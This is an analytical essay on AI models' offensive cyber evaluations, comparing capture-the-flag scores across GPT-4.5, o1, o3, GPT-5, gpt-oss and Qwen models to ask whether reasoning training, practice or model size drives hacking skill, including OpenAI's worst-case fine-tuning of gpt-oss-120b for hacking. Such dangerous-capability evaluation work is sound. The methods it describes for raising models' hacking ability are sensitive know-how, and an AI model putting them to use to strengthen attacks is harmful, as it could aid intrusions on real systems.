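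METR defines a spurious failure as one that is easy to fix and doesn't reflect a real limit on the model's capabilities. The label requires judgement, and some failures classed as spurious may not be easy to fix. METR classed about half of 152 failed GPT-4o runs as spurious. Suppose two models each complete 30% of their tasks, and that 70% of one model's failures are spurious and 50% of the other's. If a perfect harness turned every spurious failure into a success, the first would reach 79% and the second 65%. Models with equal scores can therefore differ in ability, and a better harness might have raised o1's score more than a non-reasoning model's.

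No figure of this kind has been published for GPT-4.5, so it is unclear which model's performance the harnesses lowered more. A 2026 comparison by METR gives some idea of how much a change of setup can matter. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old testing system, Vivaria, and in a newer one, Inspect.

| Time horizon in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
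| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. Only one of the two affected models had reasoning training, so the effect seems possible with or without it. The effect almost disappeared when METR repeated the comparison on newer tasks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Both systems were reasonable general-purpose setups, and a badly matched harness could hurt performance more.

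### What this implies for the hacking gap

GPT-4.5 could clearly operate the harness in OpenAI's hacking test, but a poor fit between the model and the harness might still have caused trouble in long attempts. If each command had a 3% chance of triggering a harness problem that ruined the attempt, an attempt with 10 commands would avoid the problem 74% of the time, and with 12 tries the success rate would barely fall. An attempt with 60 commands would avoid it only 16% of the time, which could in principle lower a score like o1's 13% on the professional tier to GPT-4.5's 2%.

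This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every professional challenge takes 60 commands and that the model can never recover from the problem. A poor fit with the harness could plausibly explain part of GPT-4.5's deficit, but only an unusually damaging fault would explain all of it. A better harness might also have raised o1's score, since o1 had trouble following instructions.

Reading the failed attempts would help distinguish between these explanations. METR sorted its sample of failed runs, 31 by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, into five groups.

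| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that o1's failures came from harder tasks because it succeeded on more of the easy ones. Still, in half of those failures o1 gave up too early, which a harness can sometimes prevent by telling the model to continue. Such a reminder may help less with repeated actions, GPT-4's most common failure. If GPT-4.5 mostly fails as GPT-4 did, its low professional score reflects a real weakness. If it mostly gives up early or gets its commands wrong, a better harness might have raised the score considerably.

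The gap in hacking is also much larger than METR's results would predict. On METR's curve, going from GPT-4.5's 30-minute horizon to o3's 94 minutes at most about triples the chance of success, even on the hardest tasks. Deep research, built on an early o3, had a corrected single-attempt success rate of 17.7% on the professional hacking challenges. GPT-4.5's single-attempt rate can't be higher than its score with 12 attempts, which was at most 2.5% before rounding, so deep research's rate was at least seven times as high.

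The 30-minute estimate may be too high, since METR made it quickly and on an earlier checkpoint. METR's curve also averages over many kinds of task, and success on one narrow kind could rise more steeply. But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that something specific to hacking adds to GPT-4.5's deficit. The newer models may have trained on similar puzzles, or the professional challenges may require an unusual amount of trying one approach after another. Either way, the 2% score is a poor guide to how well GPT-4.5 handles multi-step work in general.

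## Comparisons that hold the base model or the training fixed

GPT-4.5 differs from o1 and o3-mini in both its pretraining and its later training, so OpenAI's scores can't separate the two effects. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow better comparisons. Their developers often say which base model they started from, and outsiders can give several sizes of a model the same training. But most of these models are weaker than OpenAI's best, and researchers have tested them on small sets of challenges.

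The most common test is Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from four professional competitions. Each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between two models means that one solved four more challenges than the other.

### Pairs of models with the same base

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model with 671 billion parameters, and only R1 is a reasoning model. A gap between their scores would still understate the effect of reasoning training, because V3 had already learned some reasoning by imitation. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, V3's instruction training used 1.5 million examples, and models derived from internal versions of R1 wrote the ones that involve reasoning. CTF scores for the pair under matching conditions are also hard to find.

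Alibaba's Qwen models allow cleaner comparisons. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, has the same base as the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The newer Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off. The Cybench scores below come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

| Comparison | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Challenges solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
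| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 2.5% | 10% | 1 and 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 0% | 5% | 0 and 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5% | 17.5% | 2 and 7 |

No single row is convincing on its own. If QwQ solved the one challenge that its counterpart solved, it also solved three that its counterpart didn't, and two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided 25% of the time. For Qwen3-32B the figure is at least 6%. The three rows together are stronger evidence, with 13 challenges solved against 3. Equally good models would produce a gap that large between 0.2% and 2% of the time, depending on how much the solved challenges overlap. However, this calculation treats the rows as independent, and all the models attempted the same 40 challenges. Reasoning probably helps, by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points.

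Only the QwQ row measures the effect of reasoning training. The two Qwen3 rows compare the same model with thinking on and off. With thinking off, the model doesn't write a long chain of thought, but it has still had the reasoning training and may have kept habits from it, such as checking results or trying another approach. If so, the Qwen3 rows understate the effect of the training. They could also overstate it, if Alibaba put less work into the non-thinking mode than it would have put into a separate non-reasoning model.

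The same problem affects Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to teach the model "extended thinking", which users can switch on or off. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reports that the model solved about a third of Cybench within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. The improvement over the previous two generations was clear even without extended thinking. Long deliberation might therefore not be necessary for hacking, but the model had been through the same reinforcement learning whether extended thinking was on or off.

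In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it attempted with thinking turned off, according to *Section 3*, a web summary of Anthropic's report on the model. However, it could still reason between commands by using a "think" tool.

*DefenderBench* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking on a wider range of security tasks. The model's average score was slightly lower with thinking (78.4) than without (81.7). Nearly all of the difference comes from one of the eight tasks, a CTF-style attack on a simulated network, where the model scored 77% with thinking and 100% without. On a second simulated network, with 12 machines, both versions took over every machine in all five runs, and the thinking version needed fewer steps (43 on average, against 50). If the CTF-style network also had five runs, two bad ones would be enough to explain the drop. Simulated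 networks also differ considerably from the puzzles in OpenAI's test, so this is weak evidence against reasoning.

### Practice on hacking without reasoning training

One way to separate the effects of tool practice and training in long deliberation is to give a non-reasoning model only the tool practice. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with small open-weight models in *Cyber-Zero*.

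The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups from CTF contests, leaving out contests that appear in their test sets. They then used two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated V3, to turn each write-up into a simulated hacking session. One copy played the hacker without seeing the write-up. The other, which had the write-up, played the Linux terminal. It made up a plausible output for each command and could give a short hint when the hacker was stuck. The researchers kept sessions that reached the correct flag and passed several quality checks.

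Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning to train other models to imitate 9,464 of these sessions. They tested each model on 91 high-school challenges, 192 university-level ones and the 40 in Cybench, allowing one attempt per challenge and at most 40 rounds of commands. The results below are for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of non-reasoning models.

| Model | All 323 challenges, before | All 323 challenges, after | Cybench challenges solved, before and after |
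|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% | 0 and 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 14.9% | 25.7% | 2 and 7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% | 4 and 6 |

The models gained two to five Cybench challenges from imitation alone, and QwQ solved three more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So for models of this size, practice at hacking seems to help about as much as reasoning training. GPT-4.5 might have gained a lot from similar practice, so part of its deficit may come from lack of practice.

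However, the two kinds of training overlap. The prompt required the simulated hacker to explain its reasoning before each command, and to make deliberate mistakes and then correct them. Training on these sessions therefore teaches a model to recover from errors, one of the habits people credit to reasoning training. Zhuo and colleagues say that sessions a model writes in a single pass are often too linear and leave out human trial and error, which is one reason they had two models take turns.

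A model can be well practised at long software tasks and still be bad at CTFs. Cyber-Zero also tested SWE-agent-LM, a version of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs in many steps. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the challenges, while the comparable ordinary model solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none, mainly because it no longer followed instructions properly. After training on the hacking sessions, the larger version solved 26.3%, which suggests that practice helps only if it is the right kind. This may be relevant to GPT-4.5, which kept up with o1 on software but not on professional hacking challenges.

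The same group also measured how much models gain from extra knowledge in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They gave six models 658 challenges from a public archive, this time in working software environments. They then repeated the test, and for the 150 challenges that had a write-up, they included it in the prompt with the flag removed. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217.

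Those 49 extra challenges are about a third of the 150 that had write-ups. If the models could already solve 26% of the 150, the same share as in the whole set, they solved about 58% with a write-up and failed the other 42%. Many failures therefore come from not knowing the right technique, which a larger base model might fix, but many others happen even when the model is given the solution. The gain was 8 points for Qwen3-14B, 7 for Qwen3-32B and 10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it didn't clearly shrink as models got larger or better.

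### The same training at several sizes

OpenAI trained its open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in the same way, using reinforcement learning similar to o3's. The larger model has 117 billion parameters to the smaller model's 21 billion, and took almost ten times as many hours of computation to train. Comparing the two should be a good test of size, but OpenAI's written results on hacking cover only the larger model.

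Results on other tasks, from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, suggest that the answer depends on the kind of work.

| Test | Thinking level | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | low | 37.4% | 47.9% | 10.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 60.7% | 62.4% | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | low | 56.8% | 67.1% | 10.3 |
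| GPQA Diamond | high | 71.5% | 80.1% | 8.6 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | low | 35.0% | 49.4% | 14.4 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | high | 54.8% | 67.8% | 13.0 |

Longer thinking almost made up for the smaller model's size on software problems, but it barely narrowed the gap on science questions and customer service. Hacking resembles software work in some ways, but broad knowledge and careful tool use also help, so these results aren't enough to predict CTF performance with confidence.

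The Qwen3 experiments do give CTF scores for several sizes. Zhuo and colleagues trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the simulated Cyber-Zero sessions. The CTF-Dojo study used 486 successful sessions recorded from two stronger models in real environments. Within each study, every size had the same data and training settings. The table shows how many of the 323 challenges each model solved.

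| Qwen3 size | No CTF training | CTF-Dojo training | Cyber-Zero training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 43 | 61 | 75 |
| 14 billion | 65 | 83 | 94 |
| 32 billion | 71 | 103 | 108 |

Larger models solved more challenges in every column. With Cyber-Zero training, for example, quadrupling the model's size raised the score from 23% to 33%. On Cybench's professional challenges, though, the benefit stopped at 14 billion parameters. After Cyber-Zero training, the three models solved 4, 8 and 7, from smallest to largest.

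These results also allow a rough test of whether the effects of size and training add or multiply, because they cover both model sizes with and without Cyber-Zero training. Training took the 8-billion-parameter model from 43 solved challenges to 75, a gain of 32. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 71, so training should bring it to 71 + 32 = 103 if the effects add, or to 71 × 75/43, about 124, if they multiply. It reached 108. The table repeats the calculation for the other cases.

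| Smaller and larger model | Training | Predicted if effects add | Predicted if effects multiply | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion | CTF-Dojo | 89 | 101 | 103 |
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion | Cyber-Zero | 103 | 124 | 108 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion | Cyber-Zero | 94 | 116 | 90 |

The three cases don't all support the same account. In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues interpret the larger gain at 32 billion parameters as a synergy between scale and training data, and their result fits the multiplying account. But Qwen3 with Cyber-Zero training is closer to the adding account, and the larger Qwen2.5 model gained less than either account predicts. This is partly because the high-school challenges leave the larger models little room to improve, since the best ones already solve over 80% of them. On the university-level challenges, where scores are far lower, the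 larger Qwen3 model solved 26 after Cyber-Zero training, while the adding account predicts 18 and the multiplying account predicts 36.

So these experiments don't predict how well a reasoning model based on GPT-4.5 would do. They also used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the Qwen3 models had already had reasoning training. But the experiments do show that a multiplying effect isn't automatic, even when a larger model gets the same training.

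Scores also depend too much on the test setup to combine across research groups. Qwen3-Coder, a large model specialised in programming, solved 4 of the 40 Cybench challenges in the CTF-Dojo study and 10 in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). That difference is larger than any effect of reasoning in the Qwen pairs. In the same report, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved 11, one more than Qwen3-Coder, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. In several cases gpt-oss-120b gave general advice about a challenge instead of attacking it, which may have lowered its score.

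### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a skilled outsider could make it with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as good at hacking as they could. Their experiment is useful here because they gave a reasoning model a lot of extra training and then tested it on the same kind of professional challenges that GPT-4.5 did so badly on.

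The researchers started from a near-final version of the model and continued its reinforcement learning with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The model practised on 264 challenges from the high-school and collegiate tiers and a third, uncategorised set. It had a terminal and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. A model that trains too long on a small set can keep improving on that set while getting worse on everything else, so they used its score on Cybench to decide when to stop, after removing challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They used the professional tier only for the final test.

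This practice raised the professional score only slightly, and the new score stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* puts the CTF-trained model three points below o3. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, and having the model propose several commands at each step and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points, and neither would have brought the model up to o3's level.

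Wallace and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output, or abandoned promising approaches too soon. It had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so they weren't surprised that more practice on CTFs changed so little. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing found useful information in only 4%.

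The small Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, gained 5 to 11 points from imitating hacking sessions. One likely explanation is that they started with little practice at long tasks, while gpt-oss started with a lot. GPT-4.5 was probably closer to the Qwen2.5 models in this respect, so if practice has diminishing returns, more training might have helped it considerably.

The experiment can't show that o3's three-point lead over gpt-oss comes from a larger base model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of o3's base, and the researchers gave the extra training to only one size of gpt-oss, so nothing in the experiment varies size while holding training fixed. The two models also differ in their pretraining data and probably in how much reinforcement learning they had. o3 was tested as released, without the extra practice, so the same training might have widened its lead. Three points is also a small gap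 on a test where the confidence intervals are several points wide.

The experiment suggests that a high professional score does not require pretraining on GPT-4.5's scale. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so if OpenAI got 40% of that, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5 took around 2.5 × 10²⁶, roughly 80 times as many. Yet the CTF-trained gpt-oss came close to o3, which had beaten GPT-4.5 by 57 points on the professional tier that spring.

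The exact gap between gpt-oss's and GPT-4.5's scores is unknown because the test had apparently become harder. Wallace and colleagues note that their model would need hundreds of attempts per challenge to reach 50%, so o3 can't have come close to its April score of 59%. But a harder test is unlikely to have raised GPT-4.5's score of 2%. A modest amount of pretraining, followed by a lot of reasoning training and practice, therefore seems to be enough to beat GPT-4.5 easily on these challenges. However, OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss partly on text written by larger models, which would give it some of the benefit of their pretraining.

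### Whether reinforcement learning adds skill

Because gpt-oss does so well with a fairly small base model, its skill seems to come from reasoning training. But researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does. It might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

Yue and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. They gave mathematics, programming and visual problems to base models and to versions of those models trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could also already produce the lines of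 reasoning that the trained models used, so the researchers concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can introduce new patterns of reasoning.

The title of a later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), states the opposite. A curriculum starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones. This could help because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur during training. Suppose a challenge requires two techniques, and a model gets each right 1% of the time. It will solve the challenge once in 10,000 attempts, so training on that challenge alone will almost never produce a success to learn from. If the model first practises each technique separately until it gets each right half the time, it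 will solve the challenge on a quarter of its attempts.

Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition. The untrained model succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts, so it could already solve the challenge in the sense that 10,000 attempts would give it a 63% chance of at least one success. But for an attacker with a limited budget, a model with that success rate can't solve the challenge.

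The two accounts make different predictions about how scores change with the number of attempts. Take an imaginary set of 100 challenges. After reinforcement learning, a model solves 40 of them half the time and never solves the others. In the reliability account, the model could solve 60 before that training, each on 3% of attempts. In the new-skill account, it could solve only 20, each on 9% of attempts.

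| Average score | pass@1 | pass@12 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Before training, reliability account | 1.8% | 18% | 57% |
| Before training, new-skill account | 1.8% | 14% | 20% |

With one attempt, the two accounts give identical scores. With 12, their scores are still close, and training more than doubles the score in both. They separate only with many more attempts, when the untrained model overtakes the trained one in the reliability account (after about 36 attempts per challenge) but never catches up in the new-skill account. So we can't tell from OpenAI's pass@12 scores which account is right, and a large gap between the trained and untrained models at pass@12 doesn't prove that reasoning training created new hacking skills.

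Hacking tests provide little evidence of this kind. Zhuo and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 up to five attempts at each university-level challenge. Before Cyber-Zero training, it scored 2.0% with one attempt and 3.0% with two. After training, it scored 7.7% and 9.6%, and it stayed ahead of the untrained version through five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show whether the untrained version would eventually overtake the trained one, and in any case the training was a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues agree can add skills.

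The gpt-oss experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Wallace and colleagues found almost no improvement at pass@12, but extra training could have made the model more reliable on challenges it could already solve without changing that score much. They also estimated how far repeated attempts alone could take the model, using this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate on one attempt, and α describes how much repeated attempts differ. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, because the model keeps failing in similar ways. The researchers fitted the curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional tier. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that even a trained model has much ability that 12 attempts don't reveal.

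If the reliability account is right, GPT-4.5 may have learned enough in pretraining to solve many professional challenges but scored low because its success rate on each was too low to show up in 12 attempts. Reasoning training would then bring out a skill that came from pretraining, and a larger base model would raise the limit on what that training could achieve. If reinforcement learning instead creates new skills, the size of the base model matters less, and GPT-4.5 may have been unable to solve most of these challenges.

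Running GPT-4.5 many more times could help decide between them. If every professional challenge were equally hard and attempts were independent, a pass@12 of 2% would imply a success rate of about 0.17% per attempt. GPT-4.5 would then need about 80 attempts per challenge to match o1's 13%, and about 380 to match the 47% that deep research scored without web access. If its score stayed near 2% after several hundred attempts, that would be strong evidence against the reliability account, at least for hacking. CTFs suit this test better than mathematics does, because a model with hundreds of attempts might guess a short numerical answer but would almost never guess a long random flag. OpenAI now lists GPT-4.5 as deprecated, so outsiders may no longer be able to run it.

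## GPT-5 and the models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Each earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. It is therefore a poor candidate for the missing model, which would have both a very large base and reasoning training. Later models have solved most of OpenAI's professional challenges. OpenAI attributes their progress mainly to how long they can keep working on a problem, and says little about their size.

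### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, and covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks the whole development of GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's did, because OpenAI ran many more experiments. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with a projected $9 billion in 2025.

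Epoch's argument depends on how much pretraining reasoning techniques can replace. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that follows. Epoch estimates that reasoning techniques then let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With reasoning techniques, developers could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

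If skill grows with the logarithm of pretraining compute, reasoning training improves it about as much as a tenfold increase in that compute. GPT-4.5 could presumably have had reasoning training too. If the two effects add, it would then have matched a non-reasoning model with ten times its pretraining compute. So the estimate explains why OpenAI could use a smaller base model, but it doesn't imply that a larger one would have been useless.

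For hacking, a factor of ten is probably too low. Epoch lists o3 among the models trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, while most estimates put GPT-4.5 at about ten times. Yet o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 57 points on the professional tier.

Besides the limits on time and experiments, Epoch suggests two reasons why OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same training. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run in training environments, and OpenAI may not have had enough good post-training data. OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". This is an outsider's interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and it concerns coding rather than hacking.

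Epoch also says it is unclear whether an estimate of GPT-5's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model, such as GPT-4.5, if that model wrote some of GPT-5's training data.

### GPT-5's results on the challenges

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 is a system in which a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them. OpenAI presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

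OpenAI discusses the hacking challenges only for the thinking models. A score for gpt-5-main would have been very useful as a newer result for a model that doesn't reason at length. But the card doesn't establish that gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking share a base model, so even scores for both might not have isolated the effect of reasoning training.

The GPT-5 thinking models brought no improvement on the hacking challenges. OpenAI reports that o3 still had the highest score on the professional tier, and that ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and a computer, had the highest on the collegiate tier. gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini performed about equally well, although gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and the mini version only 22%. Factual knowledge of that kind apparently made little difference to the hacking scores.

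On OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios in 30 trials each, while the mini version solved one of them twice. When given a rough plan, the mini version also became the first model to break into the simulated online shop that o3 had failed to breach. OpenAI thinks gpt-5-thinking did worse probably because it typically ran for a shorter time. Two successes in 30 trials are not many, but longer runs seem to have mattered more than model size here.

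Pattern Labs, the outside testing company, found more progress than OpenAI did. It gave gpt-5-thinking 50 turns per challenge and judged it better than o3, partly because it solved several challenges that o3 had failed. One of these involved four machines. The model had to work out from log files that a client computer regularly read its connection settings from a shared folder, then change those settings so that the client connected to the attacker and sent it the flag. gpt-5-thinking first attacked the client directly and failed, then explored the network and found this approach.

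### A live contest

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive abilities of AI, entered GPT-5 in three public hacking contests in 2025. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, report that GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in the hardest, the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, ahead of 93% of the teams that solved at least one challenge. In the other two it came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so GPT-5 can't have memorised the solutions.

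GPT-5's high rank is consistent with its 27% on OpenAI's professional challenges, because a team can rank high in a difficult contest while leaving most of it unsolved. GPT-5 solved ten challenges across all three contests. Its speed also helped, since it was in the top three for a third of the ASIS contest. The teams that finished directly above and below it were ranked third and seventh in the world. That may reflect GPT-5's strength, or it may be that the best teams only needed to qualify in that round.

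People also did part of the work. They pasted each challenge into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when ChatGPT's solution failed, they gave it the error message. The three solutions that Reworr and colleagues analyse in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, a setting that uses extra test-time compute to run several lines of thought in parallel.

One of those challenges, Empties, shows how far reasoning alone can go. The challenge supplied 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing method, which hides a secret key by mixing it with random noise. GPT-5 worked out that the noise was slightly uneven, with 42% ones and 58% zeros. It also found a way to collect 760 noisy readings of every bit of the key. If a bit is 0, about 319 of its readings should be ones, and if it is 1, about 441. If the readings are treated as independent, the standard deviation is √(760 × 0.42 × 0.58),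 or about 14. The two cases are therefore almost nine standard deviations apart and easy to distinguish.

GPT-5 Pro solved the challenge in 35 minutes with two requests. Only 32 teams solved it, half of them within about six hours of its publication. The difficulty was almost entirely mathematical, with little need to explore a system or manage a long session. Reasoning training should help a great deal with a puzzle like this, but Palisade did not enter a non-reasoning model to test that.

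### From 27% to saturation

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI built for long coding tasks, scored 76% in November. The post doesn't name the difficulty tier, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers only professional challenges, so both scores are almost certainly for that tier.

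| Model | Professional score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | OpenAI, older set of challenges |
| GPT-5 | 27% | OpenAI, revised set |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% | OpenAI, revised set, up to ten context windows |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67.4% | The Standard CIO, tier and scoring unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.6% | The Standard CIO, tier and scoring unclear |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | The Bitcoin Street Journal, unconfirmed |
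| GPT-5.5 | "saturated" | OpenAI, no percentage in the text |

The apparent fall from o3 to GPT-5 comes from a change in the test. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI explains that it rebuilt the set in July 2025, adding more recent challenges, removing trivial ones and balancing the types at each level. The August results support this explanation, because o3 scored at least as high as GPT-5 on the revised set and OpenAI called the two comparable. So o3, which had solved 59% of the older set in April, probably solved not much more than 27% of the revised one. GPT-4.5's 2% also comes from the older set, so it isn't comparable with the later scores.

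OpenAI seems to have used the same scoring rule from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5. It describes the rule in almost the same words each time, with 16 rollouts per challenge and pass@12 computed over the best set.

The figures for the middle of the series are less reliable. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.2-Codex describes the model's result on the professional challenges as a further jump, which should put it above 76%. But the Spanish-language site The Standard CIO, summarising the launch figures for GPT-5.3-Codex, gives GPT-5.2-Codex only 67.4%. The figures therefore can't all be treated as one trend. Perhaps the GPT-5.3-Codex launch figures count fewer attempts or use different settings.

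GPT-5.4's 88% also has little support. The figure appears in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026), but OpenAI's text gives no percentage. In the model's card, OpenAI describes its overall cyber results as closely matching those of GPT-5.3-Codex, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-point lead over that model. The 88% may still be right if the two models' figures come from different versions of the test.

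By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had saturated the professional tier, according to OpenAI, which did not run the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro on it. Fourteen months earlier, GPT-4.5 had solved 2% of an older and apparently easier version.

### Ten context windows

OpenAI named GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes of the rise from 27% to 76% in three months. The model can use compaction, which condenses the record of a long session so that the model can continue in a fresh context window. According to the card, most cyber challenges require exploring many paths, and the commands produce long logs that quickly fill the window. GPT-4o had failed in 2024 partly for this reason. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten windows.

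If every challenge were equally hard and each new window were worth as much as a fresh attempt, extra searching alone could bring GPT-5 to the failure rate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is 24%. GPT-5 fails 73% of the challenges in 12 attempts, so with k times as much searching it would fail 0.73ᵏ of them. This reaches 24% when k is about 4.5, and ten windows would be more than enough. Real challenges vary in difficulty, and the remaining ones are the hardest, so extra searching would help less than this. Still, the rough calculation makes it plausible that a large part of the 49-point rise came from longer attempts, without a bigger base model.

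Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without fully using compaction. The model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared on Irregular's challenges, where it solved 26 of 41 and GPT-5 had solved 29. This is weak evidence about compaction, because the challenges may be short enough to fit into one context window and Irregular had little time to experiment with the feature. But it does suggest that the newer model was not much better at hacking in general.

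Compaction makes it harder to separate the effects of training from those of test conditions. Part of the gain comes from software that GPT-4.5 never had, and the rest comes from the model's ability to continue its own work coherently from a condensed record. OpenAI says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work coherently across context windows in this way. GPT-4.5 might have gained from the same software, but probably less if it tended to repeat failed ideas.

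Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) also reported that OpenAI linked the recent gains to models working longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. On the cyber range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, against 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI similarly attributed this rise to GPT-5.5's persistence at exploitation.

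Extra training for coding agents had a smaller effect in the one case where OpenAI's results allow a fairly close comparison. GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI optimised for work as a coding agent. Its pass rate on the range was 53%, compared with 47% for the ordinary GPT-5.2 reasoning model, but the 47% figure counts as failures four scenarios that OpenAI never ran. On the 11 scenarios that both models attempted, GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight and GPT-5.2 passed seven.

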